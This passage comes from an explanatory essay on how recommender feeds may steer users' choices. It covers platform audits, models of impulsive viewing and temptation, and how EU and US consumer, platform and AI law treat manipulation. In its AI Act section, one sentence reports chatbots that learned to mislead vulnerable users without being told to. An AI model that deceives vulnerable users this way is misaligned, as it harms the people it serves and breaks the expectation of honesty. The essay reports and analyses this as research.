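A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports this less well. Their choices showed no clear favouritism, with a difference of 0.5 points when they were hurried and 0.8 when they were not. But the algorithm trained on hurried choices was again more biased, with a gap of 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the other algorithm. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages out differences between individuals, which makes a small bias easier to detect. That explains why a bias appeared, but not why it was larger in the algorithm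 trained on hurried choices.

They also audited Facebook. In video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and said how much they wanted to see each post near the top of their News Feed. Posts from friends of the same race ranked 1.2 places higher than equally wanted posts from friends of other races. The researchers found no such bias in Facebook's suggestions of people to befriend. The results were similar in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

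The researchers' explanation is that people scroll through posts with little thought but consider friend requests more carefully, and a survey of 300 users supports this. But the two systems differ in other ways. The researchers also measured preferences differently, asking how much users wanted to see a post but only how familiar they were with a suggested friend.

In a smaller group of 104 users, 45% of the ten posts they most wanted to see came from their own racial group. The share was 51% among the first ten posts Facebook showed them and 60% among the last ten they had reacted to. Their reactions were therefore a poor guide to their stated preferences, and a system that learns from reactions will tend to repeat the error. It's hard to say how bad this is for the users, who have mostly just missed a few posts from friends, and it may matter more to the friends.

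### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

Companies, unlike outside auditors, can change the feed for a random group of users and track the effects for months. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports one such experiment on a large short-video platform that wanted to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use among these viewers rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the reminders stopped.

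Luo and colleagues think that many viewers liked celebrity videos but had rarely seen any, because the recommender had underestimated their interest. The reminders gave the recommender new data, and it then recommended more of them. In their view, the recommender had corrected a mistake about what people wanted. It could also have found a better way to keep people up watching. The usage figures fit both descriptions, so researchers would have to ask the viewers whether they were glad to have stayed up.

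The experiment is still the best evidence here about rewards. The people running the campaign wanted viewers to go to bed, but the recommender apparently learned from what viewers watched instead, and the feed changed in the opposite direction. If the viewers regretted those nights, this would be a clear case of steering that nobody intended.

### How far each audit gets

| Study | Did the feed affect people's state, or pick its moment? | Did they choose worse by their own standard? | Did the objective reward it? |
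|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, YouTube | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, TikTok | Unclear, since night use has other possible causes | Perhaps, since many called themselves addicted | Not tested |
| Milli and colleagues, Twitter | Partly, since readers became angrier | Not tested, though they saw political tweets they didn't want | It rewarded engagement, but perhaps not mistakes |
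| Agan and colleagues, films | The researchers hurried people themselves | Perhaps slightly, in one experiment of two | Yes, in algorithms the researchers built |
| Agan and colleagues, Facebook | Not tested | Partly, since reactions differed from stated preferences | Probably |
| Luo and colleagues, short videos | Yes, since the boost applied only from 1 to 5 a.m. | Unknown | Probably, since the feed changed afterwards |

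None of these studies establishes all three points, and the evidence is thinnest on whether people chose worse. Platforms have plenty of data on behaviour, but behaviour alone can't settle that question.

### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why with a simple model. They compare a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

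In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets a value *v* from each video and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each video, it still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it. But each video has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, which then goes on to the next one before the reflective self can leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

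The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and the impulsive self adds *p*/(1 − *p*) more. So:

*Average videos watched* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*Average net value to the user* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.5, so the user wants two videos. The platform then makes its content more moreish but no better.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Value to the user |
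|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions get longer while the user gets less out of them. Above 0.8, the reflective self can see that a visit isn't worth it, and the user quits altogether. This could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

Long sessions can also be a good sign. If *p* is 0 and *q* rises to 0.8, the user again watches five videos on average, but gets a value of 10 instead of 1. A platform that looks only at session length can't tell these two users apart. The company in the model sincerely wants to make users happy, but goes wrong because it assumes that people want whatever they watch. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about algorithms more generally, which are often built to predict clicks in the hope of identifying preferences.

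The model fits the situational account well. When *p* is 0.75, the user would do best to stop after two videos, for a value of 4, but ends up with 1. If the system earns a point per video, three of its five points depend on that loss of 3. However, like the analysis of the phone experiment, the model assumes that the reflective self is right.

The model also suggests tests a platform could run, such as inserting breaks into the feed and counting how many people leave. People who are enjoying themselves should carry on after a break, while people who are hooked should often leave. By this reasoning, the bedtime reminders should have shortened sessions. They may have failed because a video of a celebrity is more like another video in the feed than a break.

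Surveys would help too. In the model, if the value people report rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably good but too hard to stop consuming. The platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay.

### Recommending something people will actually watch

The obvious remedy, recommending what people say they value, often fails. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck explain why in *Recommendation and Temptation* (2025). One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later.

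The model scores every item on *enrichment*, what the user really gets from it, and *temptation*, how strongly it appeals at the moment of choice. People choose by a weighted mixture of the two scores, and they can always do something else instead. The example below uses invented scores and gives enrichment a weight of one quarter and temptation three quarters.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull |
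|---|---|---|---|
| Serious documentary | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Gambling online instead | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Studying instead | 10 | 2 | 4 |

If the alternative is gambling, the popular science show is the best recommendation, because the user will watch it and get 6. The user would ignore the documentary and gamble, while the cat videos would keep the user from gambling but are worth only 2. If the alternative is studying for an exam, which is worth 10, the platform should recommend the documentary, because the user will ignore it and study, whereas the science show would keep the user from studying.

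Anwar and colleagues prove that if a platform knew all of these scores, its best strategy would be to choose whatever gives the user the most expected enrichment in each round, counting what the user will do if they turn it down. They estimate the scores by comparing clicks with ratings, assuming that people think harder when they rate something than when they choose it. Their system did better than the alternatives in simulations, including some based on real film ratings from the website MovieLens. However, they had to simulate the clicks, and no actual viewer used the system.

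The method suits Netflix better than TikTok, since it assumes that people decide what to watch next, and a feed gives them little chance to. It also requires a company to send users away when they have something better to do, which a business that sells advertising has little reason to do. Agan and colleagues propose a more modest change: a platform could survey a small sample of users, learn which kinds of post people click on more than they want to, and move those down the ranking for everyone.

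### What can be said for the platforms

People choose much of what they see on these platforms. Milli and colleagues cite research showing that viewers often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies in which people who watched radical videos on YouTube tended to read similar material elsewhere, and didn't watch such videos more often as a session went on. YouTube has said that its 2019 changes cut the time people spent watching "borderline" and harmful misinformation videos by 50 to 70%.

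Platforms can also say that they don't simply maximise engagement. Brown reproduces a simplified ranking formula in which a post gains 1 point for a like that is certain to happen, 3 for a comment and 10 for a share, plus 4 times the expected viewing time. It loses points if it is likely to be clickbait, low-quality news or from a fake account. But according to *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026), short-video platforms use watch time as their main signal of engagement.

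These are good replies to the claim that algorithms turn ordinary viewers into extremists, but weaker replies to the situational account, which is concerned as much with when and how long people watch as with what they watch. The penalties in the formula, for example, don't depend on whether the viewer would rather be asleep.

A platform could measure how much of the viewing added by autoplay people regret by turning autoplay off after midnight for a random half of its users and asking both halves the next morning how much of their viewing they regretted. Suppose people with autoplay watched for 60 minutes after midnight and regretted 30 of them, while those without it watched for 35 and regretted 10. Autoplay would then have added 25 minutes of viewing and increased regretted viewing by 20 minutes, so about four fifths of the extra advertising time would have come from people choosing worse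 by their own standard.

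## Which definition the law applies

A platform that finds its users regret most of the viewing that autoplay adds hasn't necessarily broken any law. Lawmakers mostly ban more specific things, such as misleading customers, and when they use the word "manipulate" they usually leave it undefined. Their rules still imply definitions of manipulation, which we can compare by checking whether each rule requires deception, an impaired decision, intent or harm.

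### Misleading and aggressive selling in Europe

The European Union's main law on selling to consumers is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). Under Articles 6 and 7, a trader misleads people by giving false information, presenting true information deceptively, or leaving out something important, if this is likely to change what they decide. This definition is close to the trickery account. The directive also covers some hidden purposes, because traders may not mislead people about "the motives for the commercial practice".

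An annex lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush people's decisions. A shop that uses a false countdown timer for this purpose therefore breaks the law even if nobody can show how the timer affected a particular shopper. An accurate timer isn't on the list, however much it flusters people, because the rule requires both a false claim and an intent to rush people.

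Articles 8 and 9 ban aggressive selling, which means impairing people's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer. Courts consider the timing and persistence of the practice, and any unreasonable obstacles to cancelling. Under Article 9(c), they also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement".

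Article 9(c) is the closest part of the directive to the situational account. A trader can break the rule by waiting for a misfortune and exploiting it, without causing it or saying anything false. But the circumstance has to be serious. EU Monitor's summary of the directive gives a death or a serious illness as examples.

Article 5 contains a more general ban on practices that fall short of the care traders owe consumers and that "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision", so that the consumer decides differently. This definition was unchanged in the text the European Union (2026) consolidated in September.

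All these rules, like Goodin's definition, require that people decide differently than they otherwise would, but not necessarily worse. Courts therefore don't have to work out which mattress was best for each customer.

Under Article 11 of the directive, courts and authorities can also stop a practice without proof that anyone lost money or that the trader acted intentionally or negligently. By contrast, Zardiashvili defines manipulation as influence that is hidden, successful and intentional. A salesman who openly badgers a grieving widow and fails to sell her anything could break the directive while meeting only one of Zardiashvili's conditions, intent.

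### The bank that sold insurance with its loans

In 2019 Italy's competition authority fined Compass Banca €4.7 million for selling people insurance as they signed for a loan. As Hinrichs and De Hert explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (2025), the insurance was optional and covered risks unrelated to the loan. But the authority believed that many customers saw the two as a single package. It also pointed out that people who ask for loans often need money quickly.

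The authority wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. This would have changed only the timing of people's decisions, not the insurance or its price, much like moving the betting offer from 2 a.m. to noon. The bank thought seven days was disproportionate and went to court.

Italy's Council of State asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the law should take account of people's limited rationality. European courts usually judge a practice by its effect on an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The Court ruled in November 2024 that such a person can have cognitive biases. But a mere risk of bias doesn't make a practice unfair; it must be "duly established" that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances.

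According to the summary of the ruling in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), offering the loan and the insurance together isn't pressure in itself, even if it is likely to bias people. An authority that has shown a practice is unfair can require a cooling-off period, unless a less burdensome measure would work equally well.

The law now accepts that a bias can impair a decision, but it requires evidence, which a bank could help provide. Suppose 60 in 100 borrowers buy the insurance when they sign for the loan, but only 20 in 100 buy it when the bank offers it a week later. The other 40 sales depended on the timing. Some of those borrowers may have wanted insurance but not a second appointment, so the bank should let people accept the later offer with a single click. If sales still fell from 60 to 20, it would be hard to argue that the timing didn't affect people's judgement.

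### Autopilot mode

According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that "otherwise" materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The word "otherwise" implies that manipulating people is one way of distorting or impairing their decisions, which resembles the looser versions of the bypassing account. The article doesn't mention intent or harm. The examples in *Recital 67*, part of the act's preamble, include default settings that are very difficult to change.

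Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that the consumer directive or data protection law already covers, which limits its effect. The European Commission's findings on addictive design instead concern platforms' duties to assess and reduce risks. Those duties, in Articles 34 and 35, apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) explains. The risks can come from a platform's design as well as its content, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026). The Commission can therefore act against a platform without showing that it manipulated anyone.

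In February 2026, the European Commission described TikTok's users in terms close to impaired choice. It found that constantly rewarding people with new videos feeds their urge to scroll, and may make their behaviour compulsive and weaken their self-control. It criticised TikTok for ignoring warning signs, such as how long minors used the app at night, and for offering time limits that were too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system.

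None of this depends on users believing anything false. The remedies would mostly change the situation in which people decide whether to keep watching, rather than the videos themselves. The Commission's claims go further than those of most outside audits, but the Commission had access to TikTok's internal data.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", Stokel-Walker reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover.

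In July, the European Commission announced similar preliminary findings against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations depend less on engagement. Users who liked these features could presumably turn them back on, so the change would help show how many people want them. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) considers the decision's legal basis contestable and explains the decision more by its strategic and symbolic value.

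In November, the European Commission made another finding against TikTok, about "rabbit holes". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes how people who interact with videos about sadness or body image see more and more of them, which can harm their mental health. This complaint differs from the one about self-control. A lonely teenager might sincerely want each video and still end up worse off, so it is less clear that this counts as manipulation under the situational account.

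These findings are all preliminary, and the companies can still contest them. The February findings against TikTok were still not final in early November, according to AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026).

### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be psychological or financial, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover,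 according to the law firm CMS in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*.

The article is less clear about intent. Unless a technique is subliminal, it must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, but the distortion can be the system's effect rather than its objective. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. It could then cover chatbots like those Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to mislead vulnerable users without being told to. But a company could reasonably reply that a technique nobody chose isn't purposeful. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* points out that each case needs its own assessment and that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding.

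Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised an earlier draft for leaving its main terms undefined. They proposed that an informed decision requires understanding, accurate information, awareness of the AI system's influence, and absence of manipulation. The last condition makes the definition circular if manipulation is defined as impairing an informed decision. They also objected that the draft covered changes in behaviour but not in preferences. A system could then spend months changing what someone wants and escape the ban if their behaviour changed only much later.

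Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies even without deception or hidden influence. In the final text, the vulnerability must be due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The draft that Franklin and colleagues quote was broader, covering "any of the vulnerabilities" of a person and including personality traits among its examples.

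The narrower list matters for the situational account because Article 5(1)(b) protects groups that are vulnerable for lasting reasons and mostly leaves out people who are vulnerable only briefly. Calo's dieter, for example, is vulnerable for twenty minutes outside a doughnut shop, but isn't old, disabled or poor.

The Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. Hinrichs and De Hert expect it to deal with consumers' vulnerabilities online, but doubt that the Commission will go far while it is trying to reduce digital regulation. In *From Dark Patterns to Fair Play*, the law firm Goodwin calls the existing rules fragmented and expects the act to make them more consistent. Freshfields, another law firm, warns that the act could overlap with laws that regulators have barely begun to enforce.

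### Deception and unfairness in America

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which it treats as separate wrongs. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent for either.

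Unfairness therefore doesn't require a falsehood. In its 1980 policy statement, the FTC said it aims to stop sellers who create, or take advantage of, an obstacle to "the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", not to second-guess consumers' decisions. This is close to the situational account, and it covers both firms that put people in a state where they choose badly and firms that wait until people are in one. The main difference is that the FTC must also show substantial injury, and emotional harm alone usually isn't enough.

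The largest American dark pattern case relied mostly on wrongs more familiar than manipulation. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled people in Prime without their informed consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC said the cancellation process, which Amazon called "Iliad", had four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. A 2010 law requires online subscription sellers to disclose the main terms before taking billing details, obtain informed consent, and provide a simple way to cancel.

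In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken this law by taking people's billing details before disclosing the terms. Days later Amazon settled for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime. The ruling concerned missing information, while the cancellation process changed people's options by making it harder to leave. The FTC didn't have to show that customers were tired or hurried for either part of the case. This fits the dark pattern experiments, in which hidden information and obstruction were among the most effective designs.

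In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their platforms and failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed the platforms' addictive features for damaging her mental health. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about children's safety.

A jury can find a company negligent without deciding whether it manipulated anyone, because negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care to avoid harm. New Mexico's law is closer to the situational account, because it bans taking advantage of someone's "lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity" to a grossly unfair degree. But the state also accused Meta of misleading the public, so the penalty wasn't only for exploiting children's weaknesses. Neither verdict binds juries in other cases.

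### The 2 a.m. offer under each rule

The betting app's 2 a.m. offer has accurate terms, so it isn't deceptive under American law. It probably isn't misleading under the European directive either, unless the company lies about its motives, for example by calling the bonus a reward for loyalty when the customer's losses prompted it.

The app might be selling aggressively, since it chose the timing and knew about the losses. But one message that the customer can ignore is hardly pressure, and losing £200 is less serious than a bereavement. The case would be stronger if the app sent ten messages to someone who had just lost their rent money.

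Article 5 of the European directive is more promising. When a trader aims a practice at a particular group, a court considers its effect on the average member of that group. If a company targets people who have just lost money, a court may therefore judge the practice by its effect on them rather than on an ordinary shopper.

The word "average" is difficult to interpret. In the worked example, only 40% of customers accept, even at night. The typical customer therefore declines at either hour, so a court could conclude that the average consumer's behaviour hasn't changed. But the directive's preamble describes the average consumer test as a matter for judgement rather than statistics, so a court could also conclude that it has.

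The AI Act applies only if an AI system is involved, for example in choosing when to send the offer. A single loss of £20 isn't significant harm, though months of such losses might be. Article 5(1)(b) might cover a bettor with a gambling disorder or heavy debts, but probably not someone who is just tired and losing.

The best argument under American law is that the practice is unfair. If fatigue led an extra 44,000 people in a million to accept, as estimated earlier, and each lost $20, the total loss would be $880,000. The FTC can treat small losses to many people as substantial. The company would reply that customers could have avoided the loss by ignoring the message or turning off notifications. The outcome would then depend largely on how hard it is to do either at that hour.

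| Rule | Deception needed? | Impaired decision needed? | Intent needed? | Harm needed? | The 2 a.m. offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, misleading practices | Yes, or missing information | No, but the decision must be likely to change | No | No | Probably allowed |
| EU directive, aggressive practices | No | Yes, or likely | No, but Article 9(c) requires knowledge | No | Probably allowed, unless it is persistent |
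| EU directive, general ban | No | Yes, or likely | No | No | Arguably banned |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No | Yes | No | No | Very unlikely to apply |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No, if the technique is subliminal or manipulative | Yes | Disputed | Significant | Doubtful |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No | No, but behaviour must be distorted | No | Significant | Banned at most for some bettors |
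| FTC, deception | Yes | No | No | No, but it must matter to the decision | Allowed |
| FTC, unfairness | No | No, but the injury must be hard to avoid | No | Substantial | Arguably banned |

National gambling rules may matter more than any of these. The European directive lets countries set their own conditions for licensing gambling companies, so a country could ban bonus offers between midnight and 6 a.m.

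### Is "impaired" too vague to enforce?

A company can check whether a claim is true before publishing it, but it can't look up how tired a person must be before steering them counts as manipulation. If 2 a.m. is too late, it is hard to say why 11 p.m. isn't. Hinrichs and De Hert expect courts in different countries to interpret the Compass Banca ruling differently. Fines can reach 7% of turnover, so companies can fairly complain if they can't tell in advance what the law forbids.

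Courts have long judged impaired decisions, because people can cancel contracts they made under undue influence. In 1964 police in California arrested a schoolteacher, Donald Odorizzi, on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. After he had gone forty hours without sleep, two school officials came to his flat, urged him to resign immediately and told him there was no time to consult a lawyer. He signed the resignation, but tried to get his job back after the court dismissed the criminal charges.

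An appeal court decided in 1966 that Odorizzi had a case for undue influence, although it rejected his claims of fraud and duress. The court listed signs that persuasion has gone too far, including an unusual time or place, a demand to finish at once, several persuaders, and no chance to get advice. Most of these are features of the situation in which a person chooses, and the judges could recognise them without measuring exactly how tired the person was.

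The comparison is imperfect because those judges were considering one evening and one man, who wanted only to undo his resignation, while a betting company needs a rule it can apply to a million messages before sending them. But the company has evidence that no judge had in 1966, since it can compare how many people accept the same offer at different hours. A regulator could require it to explain any offer that sells several times better late at night.

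Cooling-off periods also let lawmakers avoid the problem, because nobody has to prove that a customer's judgement was impaired. EU consumers have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, and Americans have three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. But these rules also apply to sellers who did nothing wrong, and many customers who could cancel never get round to it.

A right to cancel is of little use to a bettor whose bet is over within an hour, and the EU's 14-day right excludes gambling. A delay before the bet would work better. The law could, for example, require customers who accept a bonus at night to confirm it after noon before they can use it. If 40 customers accepted and only 5 confirmed, the company would lose 35 sales. That number would give the regulator a rough measure of how much the late hour had impaired people's decisions, though some of the 35 would simply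 have forgotten to confirm.
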